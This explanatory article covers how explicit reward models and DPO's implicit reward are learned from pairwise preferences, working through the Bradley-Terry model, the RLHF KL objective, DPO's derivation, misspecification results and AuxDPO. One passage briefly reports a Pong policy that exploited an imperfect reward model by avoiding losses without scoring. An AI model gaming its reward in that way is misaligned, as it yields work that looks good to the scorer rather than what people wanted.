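# Explicit reward models and DPO's implicit reward: what pairwise preference training captures and misses about relative quality

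## How is a reward learned from pairwise comparisons?

A language model is a program that continues text. After its first training, on a very large body of writing, it can produce both good and bad answers. Preference training is a late stage in which developers try to make the good answers more likely, using judgements about which answers are better. The data are usually pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. Developers can use the pairs to train a second model, called an explicit reward model, to give any answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Or they can train the language model directly on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), after which its own probabilities supply a score, called the implicit reward.

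A pairwise comparison records which answer was better, but not by how much. Explicit reward models and DPO still produce scores that differ by specific amounts, for example 0.3 for one pair and 4 for another. How closely do those amounts match the real difference in quality, and which kind of score is the better guide when the two disagree?

### Why people compare instead of scoring

People could instead grade each answer, say from 1 to 10, but they grade inconsistently. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) notes that even after careful training, scales vary between participants, and within one participant from one day to another. Grades otherwise seem more informative than comparisons, since two grades can be turned into a comparison but not the reverse.

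Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested comparison against numerical scoring on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people, randomly assigning each person either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. Then they converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both versions. Direct comparison produced fewer errors and took less time on all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for comparisons derived from numbers, and the median time was 84 seconds instead of 305.

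The gap was smallest, 29% against 31%, for rating advertising taglines, which is probably the task closest to judging a language model's answer. Taglines have no correct rating, so "error" there meant disagreement between people. The gain in accuracy may therefore be modest for text. A comparison also provides only one bit of information, and Shah and colleagues found that comparisons give better final estimates only when their noise is low enough.

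In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) also gave consistency as their main reason for collecting comparisons when they trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from human judgements. In a separate test, they used computer-generated labels to compare learning from comparisons with learning from scores. On the robot tasks, where the scale of the true scores varied widely, comparisons worked much better. Neither method was consistently ahead on Atari games.

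### What a preference pair contains

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Suppose an annotator reads two answers to "Why is the sky blue?" side by side and picks "Air scatters blue light strongly" over "The sky reflects the sea". The first becomes the chosen answer and the second the rejected answer. These labels are relative. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that every answer on offer may be wrong, in which case the pair records only which was less bad.

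Annotators often give more detail than pairwise data includes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, participants chose from five options, ranging from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Lambert describes five-point and eight-point scales, which developers commonly reduce to which answer won. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine answers gave 36 pairs.

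People comparing the same two answers don't always agree with each other, or with their own earlier choices. The annotators who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and made the same choice in 68% of them. They were more consistent when they had first rated one answer much better (73.9%) than when they had rated it slightly better (58.6%). The sample is small, but the result fits the expectation that choices become more random as the two answers get closer in quality.

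### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model describes noise of this sort. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the probability of an annotator preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

```
P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Here r(A) is the score of answer A to the given prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the answer about scattering has a score of 1.4 and the answer about the sea a score of 0.4. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 annotators in 100 will prefer the first answer. For a difference of 2, it predicts about 88 in 100. The score difference is the logarithm of the odds, so each further point multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. Christiano and colleagues note the similarity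 to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one will beat the other.

A single score has no meaning by itself, because the prediction depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.4 and 100.4, for example, would give the same prediction as 1.4 and 0.4.

Other curves could turn a difference in reward into a probability. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects the arguments for the Bradley–Terry model and proves that, under plausible constraints, it is the simplest model by an explicit measure of simplicity. That simplicity is a good reason for a statistician to start with the model, but it isn't evidence that people judge this way. The lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists ways people depart from the model. For example, their preferences can drift or depend on how someone frames the choice.

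Nobody knows the hidden scores in advance. Developers work backwards from the choices and look for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For a single pair this means making the following quantity, the logistic loss, as small as possible:

```
loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )
```

| r(chosen) − r(rejected) | Predicted probability of the observed choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
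| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

The loss is large when the rejected response scores higher than the preferred one. As the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's, the loss falls more and more slowly and never reaches zero.

### The explicit reward model

Chess players meet many opponents, so a list with one rating per player is enough. Most answers from a language model appear in at most a few comparisons, and developers will later need to score new answers that have no rating. An explicit reward model is therefore a neural network that computes a score from the text itself.

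Developers nearly always build this network out of an existing language model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and after each token it produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which encodes the text so far. In ordinary use a last layer, the unembedding layer, converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Ouyang and colleagues removed that layer and had the model output a single number instead. The standard replacement is a linear layer, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the score as an inner product:

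```
r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)
```

where x is the prompt, y the answer, h(x, y) the hidden state and u the list of learned weights. In the implementation that Lambert gives, the hidden state comes from the last token, by which point the network has processed the whole prompt and the whole answer.

Training goes through the pairs in small batches. Say the untrained model gives the scattering answer 0.2 and the sea answer 0.5. The difference is −0.3, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 43%, and the loss is 0.85. The training program then works out how each weight affected that loss and shifts all the weights slightly, so that the first score rises relative to the second. Because the same weights score every answer, the model generalizes to answers that no annotator has read, and their scores can become more or less accurate.

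Reward models overfit easily, fitting the particular training pairs but getting worse on new ones. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to train for a single pass over the data. Ouyang and colleagues found that even one pass caused overfitting when they shuffled all the pairs together, because each answer then came up several times. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt at once. They also divided the annotators into five groups and tested reward models on the group left out of training. The models predicted the choices of the annotators they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, which is roughly how often the annotators agreed with one another.

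### Using the score to train a language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This language model is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever selects the actions. Here, a policy is a probability distribution over answers.

It builds up the probability of an answer token by token. Given the prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible first token, then, given the prompt and the first token, to every possible second token, and so on. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these:

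```
π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …
```

Suppose each word of "Air scatters blue light strongly" is one token, and the policy gives the five words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The probability of the answer is their product, 0.01 (leaving aside the marker that ends it). Over hundreds of tokens such products become very small, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of this answer is the natural logarithm of 0.01, about −4.6. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and more likely answers have log-probabilities closer to zero.

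Training the policy only to get a high score from the reward model tends to go wrong, because the reward model is an estimate and is most accurate for answers like those it was trained on. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong when they trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of a run. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the volleys went on endlessly.

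RLHF guards against this by holding the policy close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

```
KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of ( log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) )
                over answers y that the policy π writes
```

It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy makes some answers much likelier than the reference model did. The full objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, is to maximize

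```
average reward of the policy's answers − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)
```

The developers choose a positive number, beta (β), that sets how heavily the model is penalized for moving away from the reference model. To see how this penalty trades off against the score, suppose the two answers about the sky are the only possible answers, with scores of 1.4 and 0.4, and the reference model writes each of them half the time.

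| How often the policy writes the higher-scoring answer | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 1.20 | 0.19 | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| 99% | 1.39 | 0.64 | 1.33 | 0.75 |

With a beta of 0.1, a policy improves its objective value by writing the higher-scoring answer almost every time, but with a beta of 1, doing so lowers that value below what it would have been had the policy never changed.

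Real answers are too numerous to list in a table, so training relies on samples. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. The training program then subtracts a penalty, which is beta times the difference between the answer's log-probability under the policy and under the reference model. A reinforcement learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to make answers with a high net score more likely. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty also preserves variety, because without it the policy can collapse to a single high-scoring answer.

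### From taste tests to DPO

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. In a later survey, *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sports as the most notable uses of paired comparisons. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues fitted the scores with deep neural networks and trained a policy on them at scale. With 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour. Other researchers applied the approach to text, at first mainly to summaries. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to a wide range of instructions. Their annotators preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

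RLHF in this form is laborious because developers have to train several models and keep generating text throughout the last stage. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It rewrites the same objective so that the Bradley-Terry loss applies to the policy's own probabilities. Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant of it. The data have changed less than the algorithms. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, observe that the later variants still learn from pairwise comparisons, and that human labels often cost much more than generating extra answers. According to Lambert, many newer teams have another AI model judge the answers instead.

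An explicit and an implicit reward model can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. Razin and colleagues stress that the two then differ only in how they compute an answer's reward.

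## How does DPO turn a language model into a reward model, and when do the two rewards agree?

The RLHF objective balances reward against distance from a reference model. For any given reward, a short formula gives the exact optimal policy without reinforcement learning. Researchers knew this formula before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the probabilities assigned by the policy and the reference model, then fit that expression to preference pairs.

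### The best policy for a known reward

Take a single prompt x, and suppose the policy can be any probability distribution over answers. The policy that maximizes average reward minus beta times the KL divergence is then

```
π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) = sum over all answers y of π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )
```

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. It then divides by Z(x), the normalizing constant, so that the results add up to 1. Z(x) depends on the prompt but is the same for every answer to it.

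To see why no other policy does better, solve the formula for the reward:

```
r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)
```

Putting this expression in place of the reward turns the objective for any policy π into

```
β log Z(x) − β × KL( π ‖ π* )
```

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is maximized exactly when π equals π*.

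Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and beta is 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × e^reward | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.79, and dividing each entry by Z gives the last column. Answer B is slightly less likely than under the reference model, even though its reward of 1 is above that model's average of 0.7, because an answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, which is 1.03 here. At β = 10, the best policy gives the three answers probabilities of 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, close to the reference model's, while at β = 0.1 it gives answer C more than 99.9%.

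We can't use the formula directly with a real language model because Z sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers exactly 100 tokens long.

### From the policy back to the reward

The reward is the sum of two parts, β log(π* / π_ref) and β log Z. Anyone with both models can compute the first part by running the answer through each of them. In the example, it comes to −1.03 for A, −0.03 for B and 0.97 for C. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so each value is too low by 1.03, which is β log Z, the part that nobody can compute for a real model.

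The Bradley-Terry model makes the missing part irrelevant. It uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so subtraction removes it:

```
r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log( π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) )
```

In the example, C's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than A's, with both the true and the computed rewards. The probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another therefore depends only on the best policy and the reference model.

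DPO puts the policy in training, π, where this equation has π*. That defines the implicit reward, written r̂, and the loss for a preference pair:

```
r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

loss = −log σ( r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected) )
```

This is the explicit reward model's logistic loss with r̂ in place of r. Training now adjusts the language model's own weights, and the policy is finished when the loss stops falling.

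In the sky example, the reference model gives the chosen answer, about scattering, a probability of 0.01 and the rejected answer, about the sea, 0.02. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. After some training steps, the policy gives the two answers probabilities of 0.02 and 0.005. With a beta of 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues, the implicit reward is 0.1 × log 2 = 0.07 for the chosen answer and 0.1 × log ¼ = −0.14 for the rejected one. The implicit reward margin is 0.21, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 55%, and the loss is 0.59.

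At this beta, an implicit reward margin of 1 would require a much larger shift in the odds between the two answers, by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. In long answers, small changes to each token's probability can add up to this shift. If both answers have 200 tokens, it is enough for the log-probability of each token to rise by 0.025 on average in the chosen answer and fall by as much in the rejected one.

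Multiplying the reference probability by exp(r̂/β) gives back π, with a normalizing constant of 1. Every language model, even a badly trained one, is therefore the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. This is why DPO needs no second stage, but it also means that having an implicit reward is no evidence that the reward is good. DPO's success depends on whether fitting the pairs produces a reward that matches what people prefer.

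The normalizing constant also cancels when the data are rankings of several answers. Rafailov and colleagues show this by deriving a DPO loss from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings.

### What a training step does

Training moves the model's weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the opposite of the gradient. For one pair the gradient is

```
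−β × σ( r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen) ) × [ ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) ]
```

Here ∇ log π(y) gives the rate at which the log-probability of answer y changes with each weight. The bracket combines a term that raises the chosen answer's log-probability with one that lowers the rejected answer's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so the chosen answer can still become less likely, which is called likelihood displacement.

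The factor σ in front of the bracket scales the step. It is 0.88 when the implicit reward of the rejected answer is 2 higher than that of the chosen one, 0.5 when the two are equal, and 0.12 when the chosen answer leads by 2. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly therefore get the most weight. The explicit reward model's gradient has the same weighting, because its loss is the same function of the margin. The two methods differ inside the bracket, where an explicit reward model has the gradients of its scores.

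The weighting matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without the weighting. On summaries of Reddit posts, the trained model produced long strings of the word "when". A log-probability has no lower limit, so without the weighting, training can always improve its objective by making a rejected answer even less likely.

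### Rewards that differ by a constant

The example turned true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 into implicit rewards of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Is that a loss of information? Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt:

```
r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x)   for every answer y
```

Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, since f(x) drops out of every difference. They also lead to the same best policy. Adding 100 to each reward in the example multiplies both Z and every entry in the table's fourth column by e^100, so the probabilities don't change. Doubling the rewards to 0, 2 and 4, however, raises the best policy's probability of answer C from 53% to 80%.

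If the reference model gives every answer some probability, each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member that has the form of an implicit reward. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any member of the family gives this one. If two members had this form and differed by f(x), their policies would differ by the factor exp(f(x)/β) on every answer. Since the probabilities of both policies add up to 1, that factor must be 1 and f(x) must be zero. Writing the reward as a log-ratio therefore only fixes the per-prompt constant that comparisons leave undetermined, and the reward can still represent any pattern of Bradley-Terry preferences.

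Implicit rewards for different prompts therefore don't share a zero point. An answer with an implicit reward of 0.97 isn't necessarily better than one with a reward of 0.5 on another prompt, because β log Z(x) may differ between the prompts. Explicit scores have the same weakness in principle, since their level for each prompt is only a by-product of the network's shared weights.

The constant doesn't change which policy is best, but according to Rafailov and colleagues, reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model can become unstable without a correction for it, because the estimated gradients vary too much. Earlier projects corrected for it by learning a separate estimate of the constant or by subtracting the score of a human-written answer. DPO's implicit reward already includes this correction.

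### What agreement requires

The explicit and implicit rewards agree if they give the same difference in reward between any two answers to the same prompt. The argument so far assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators and that the policy can be any distribution. Such a policy, in which the probability of each answer to each prompt can be adjusted separately, is called tabular. A language model has billions of weights, but they determine the probabilities of far more answers, and changing the weights to suit one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

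The reference model must also give each answer some probability, because otherwise the implicit reward involves a division by zero. It is just as important that each answer appears in the comparisons. Suppose annotators only compare A with B in the three-answer example. Minimizing the DPO loss then fixes the ratio between those two probabilities at 1 to 1.63 but leaves C's probability free. Up to rounding, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.004, 0.006 and 0.99. An explicit reward model gets no information about C from these comparisons either, but the second stage of RLHF applies the KL penalty to whatever the policy writes. This discourages a large rise in C's probability unless the reward model gives C a high score. DPO's loss applies beta only to the answers in the pairs, so it does not limit C in this way.

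Coverage is a practical problem because annotated answers often come from a model other than the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues advise using the model that wrote the answers as the reference. When that model wasn't available, as with Anthropic's dialogue data, they reduced the mismatch by training a model to imitate the chosen answers and using it as the reference.

Finally, both methods must reach the optimum of their objectives, with enough labels to average out the annotators' noise. Rafailov and colleagues tested how well the methods optimize in a setting where the true reward was known. GPT-2-large, a small language model, continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive each continuation was. Over 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest true reward at every distance from the reference model. It beat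 even a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores. That version was optimizing the right objective with the right reward, so it must have stopped short of the best policy. Because the exact result describes only the optima, it is little help in predicting how two training programs compare when one of them falls short.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a further condition: the best policy under the RLHF objective must give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. They are right that this condition can fail. For example, if the reference model gives the chosen answer 10% and the rejected answer 90%, the chosen answer's true reward is higher by 1, and beta is 1, then the best policy gives the chosen answer only 23%, even though 73% of annotators prefer it.

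However, this doesn't distinguish the two methods. The equation for the reward difference holds for any reference model, and with unlimited labels a flexible enough policy trained with DPO reaches its lowest loss at the same 23%. Yang and colleagues say that RLHF also ends with a policy that favours the rejected answer. Their condition describes when people would want the solution that both methods share. Adding constraints to the objective to enforce that condition, as they do, is reasonable, but it replaces the RLHF objective with a different one.

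### A policy that cannot express the true reward

The tabular policy is the one requirement here that no language model meets. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) analyze what DPO does without it. They assume unlimited comparisons, annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and perfect minimization of the loss, so any error can come only from the policy's limits.

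Every setting of the policy's weights defines one implicit reward. All the settings together define a set of rewards that the policy can express, and the true reward usually lies outside it. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then picks the expressible reward r that minimizes

```
sum over pairs of  n(pair) × KL( true preference probability ‖ probability predicted by r )
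```

where n(pair) is the number of times annotators compared the two answers. The KL divergence is between two yes-or-no distributions, such as 73% against 60%. If some expressible reward matches all the preferences, every term is zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise DPO has to accept errors somewhere, and it accepts them on the pairs that annotators compared least.

Their smallest example has one prompt and three answers, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number t and gives the answers probabilities proportional to

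```
e^t,  e^(−t),  1
```

At t = 0 the policy is the reference model, and all three answers are equally likely. Raising t makes answer 1 more likely and answer 2 less likely. Under the true rewards, both should become more likely relative to answer 3, but the policy cannot do this.

The implicit rewards of answers 1 and 3 always differ by βt. Their true rewards differ by 1, so if almost all of the comparisons are between these two answers, DPO sets βt to about 1. With β = 10, t is then about 0.1. This value predicts the preferences between answers 1 and 3 almost perfectly, but it also makes answer 2 less likely. Answer 2 is the best of the three, but the comparisons that involve it are too few to prevent this.

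An explicit reward model with a separate score for each answer would recover the differences between 2, 3 and 1, no matter how lopsided the counts were. RLHF would then choose t to maximize the average reward minus the KL penalty, which would move t in the opposite direction.

| Policy (β = 10) | t | Answer 1 (reward 2) | Answer 2 (reward 3) | Answer 3 (reward 1) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
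| Reference model | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between 1 and 3 | 0.100 | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 1.97 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all comparisons | −0.043 | 31.9% | 34.8% | 33.3% | 2.01 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.053 | 31.6% | 35.1% | 33.3% | 2.02 |

DPO has left the policy worse than it was before training. RLHF with an accurate reward cannot do that, because the policy can always stay at the reference model, where the penalty is zero. DPO moves t in the wrong direction if annotators compare answers 1 and 3 more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs, and in the right direction below that ratio.

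The changes in the table are tiny because a beta of 10 holds the policy close to the reference model. Gopalan and colleagues built their general theory for large betas, where they can treat the set of expressible rewards as flat. At a beta of 0.1, which is a common setting, DPO would set t to about 10 and give answer 1 more than 99.9% of the probability, whereas RLHF would give answer 2 more than 99.9%.

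The reference model in this example gives each answer a third of the probability, so coverage is as even as possible. Earlier work had argued that DPO needs good coverage to find the best policy, and the example proves that good coverage isn't enough.

The three-answer example proves that DPO can fail on perfect data, not that it often does, because it relies on skewed comparison counts and the extreme case of a policy with one adjustable number. Still, developers rarely choose comparison counts with this problem in mind. Han and colleagues show that the choice of pairs matters even when the policy can express the best solution. With a limited number of labels, some sets of pairs determine the policy more precisely than others, and Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on how far the trained policy falls short. More labels shrink the error in their setting, but in the three-answer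 example, adding labels in the same proportions does not correct the wrong value of t.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues also propose a repair, AuxDPO. It gives every answer in the training data an extra adjustable number, an offset δ, which adds to the implicit reward inside the loss:

```
−log σ( r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected) + δ(chosen) − δ(rejected) )
```

With free offsets this would be pointless. The offsets could explain all the preferences by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore restricts them to changes in the reward that would leave the RLHF solution where it is. Near the reference model, these are the offsets for which

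```
average of  δ(x, y) × ∇ log π_ref(y | x)  = 0
```

over answers that the reference model writes. For large models, the training program enforces this only approximately, with a penalty that it computes on each batch of pairs.

In the three-answer example, raising t increases the log-probability of answer 1 as fast as it lowers that of answer 2, and at first it doesn't change that of answer 3. The restriction therefore requires answers 1 and 2 to have the same offset. Subtracting 1 from the true rewards gives 1, 2 and 0 without changing the differences between them. Implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, plus offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0, match these values exactly. At a beta of 10, an implicit reward of −0.5 for answer 1 means a t of about −0.05, which is the RLHF solution. Because the match is exact for every pair, the counts no longer affect the result.

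To test AuxDPO on language models, Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. They evaluated the models on RewardBench 2, which has prompts with chosen and rejected answers, and on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that they turned into pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. They trained some models on part of the benchmark used for testing and others on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the chosen or correct answer.

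AuxDPO did better than DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. The gap was widest on RewardBench 2 after training on UltraFeedback. Relative to the untrained models, AuxDPO raised accuracy there by 32% for Llama 3.1 8B and 43% for Llama 3.2 1B, while DPO raised it by 14% for both. For Qwen3 0.6B, AuxDPO raised accuracy by 18% and DPO lowered it by 8%.

Llama 3.1 8B also wrote its own answers to the MMLU-Pro questions, which is closer to ordinary use than ranking two given answers.

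| Training method | Correct after training on UltraFeedback | Correct after training on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

These are large gains for a small change to the loss. Two other DPO variants, IPO and DPOP, scored between DPO and AuxDPO in both columns. In other runs that trained only some of the model's layers, AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was particularly clear when very few weights could change, as we would expect if the problem is that the policy cannot express the reward.

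The experiments are weaker evidence for the explanation than for the method. The comparison didn't include RLHF, so it isn't clear that AuxDPO brought these models closer to the RLHF solution. An offset for each training answer might also help in other ways, for example by compensating for incorrect labels.

### When the explicit reward is the worse one

In the three-answer case, the explicit reward model could represent the true reward perfectly, but the policy could not represent the best solution. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, also analyze the reverse case and all the other combinations. They again assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, and they judge each final policy by its true average reward minus the KL penalty.

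| | Explicit reward model can express the true reward | Explicit reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the best solution | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot express the best solution | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

The example from Gopalan and colleagues belongs in the bottom left cell. RLHF does well there because it first learns the reward without error, then makes its trade-offs based on the average reward, which is the quantity that matters. DPO has to make trade-offs while fitting the preferences.

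In the top right cell, DPO has the advantage. RLHF loses information when it fits a reward model that is too simple to the preferences, and reinforcement learning can't recover that information. This is realistic because developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite InstructGPT, which used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion.

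When both models fall short, DPO and reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model give identical results if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy can express implicitly. Both methods then fit the same reward to the same pairs, and the DPO policy is already the best policy for that reward. In this case, an online version of DPO, which keeps collecting comparisons of answers that the current policy writes, can do better than either.

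Shi and colleagues checked these predictions with GPT-2-large, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than DPO with the weakened policy and worse with the weakened reward model, as the table predicts. The experiment used the online version of DPO, three repetitions and a small, old model, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests whether the theory holds at today's scale.

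In a typical project, Shi and colleagues think the policy is more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size, because its task is harder. A reward model scores finished answers, but a policy writes one token at a time, and its choice of each token has to reflect how good the answer is likely to become. If answers that begin with "Air" mostly turn out well, the best policy already favours "Air" as the first word. The implicit reward therefore has to encode a forecast for every possible beginning. That forecast depends on how the reference model tends to continue from there as well as on the true reward, so even a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

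They also argue that this makes DPO need more data. Their proof covers two-token answers whose reward depends on only k of the first token's d features. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, so its squared error shrinks in proportion to k log d / n, where n is the number of comparisons. DPO's error shrinks in proportion to d / n, because the forecast for the first token mixes in features that don't affect the reward. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 69, compared with 1,000 for d, ignoring constants.

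The proof is narrower than this suggests. The faster rate holds for an estimator that searches for the best small set of features, which is impractical when there are many features. For a practical estimator, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error shrinks in proportion to the square root of k log d / n. Their lower limit on DPO's error applies once n is around d² or more, and with that much data the guarantee for the practical estimator is no better than DPO's limit. Ordinary reward model training uses neither estimator. The token-by-token argument is more convincing than the rates. In a small experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, explicit reward learning did better than DPO as the data became scarcer.

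Shi and colleagues also use their table to classify earlier results from other groups. Most of these results favour RLHF, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a good reward model or a limited policy. They classify the film review experiment by Rafailov and colleagues as a case where DPO beat PPO because the reward model was weak. That may explain part of the result, but DPO also beat the PPO runs that used the true reward. The reward can't explain why PPO lost in those runs. More likely, reinforcement learning didn't find the best policy, a possibility that Shi and colleagues exclude from their table by assuming perfect optimization.

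## How much about relative quality can a pairwise label reveal?

Explicit reward models and DPO learn from the same labels, so neither can recover information that the labels lack. One label indicates only that A is better than B. Several labels on the same pair also give the proportion that prefer A, which the Bradley-Terry model converts into a difference in reward between A and B.

### From agreement to a gap

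In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that one is preferred to the other. If a share p of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting gap is therefore ln(p / (1 − p)). This is about 2.2 if 9 of 10 annotators prefer A, and about 0.4 if 6 of 10 do. But ten labels give only a rough estimate. A result of 9 out of 10 is compatible with a true share from about 60% to 98%, and therefore with a gap from about 0.4 to 4.

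When every annotator prefers A, widening the reward gap between A and B always lowers the loss, so no finite gap fits best. A single label is always unanimous, and preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt. Even developers who collect several labels often keep only the majority vote, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats preference training as a kind of voting. Training then treats a 9-to-1 split the same as a unanimous vote.

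Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that in DPO an infinite reward gap drives the probability of the rejected answer to zero whatever beta is. The policy can therefore end up far from the reference model even when developers have set a heavy penalty for departing from it. They think RLHF suffers less because developers regularize the explicit reward model, which keeps its scores finite.

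In practice, training stops long before any gap becomes infinite. For an isolated pair with one label, the size of the gap then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, neither of which is related to quality.

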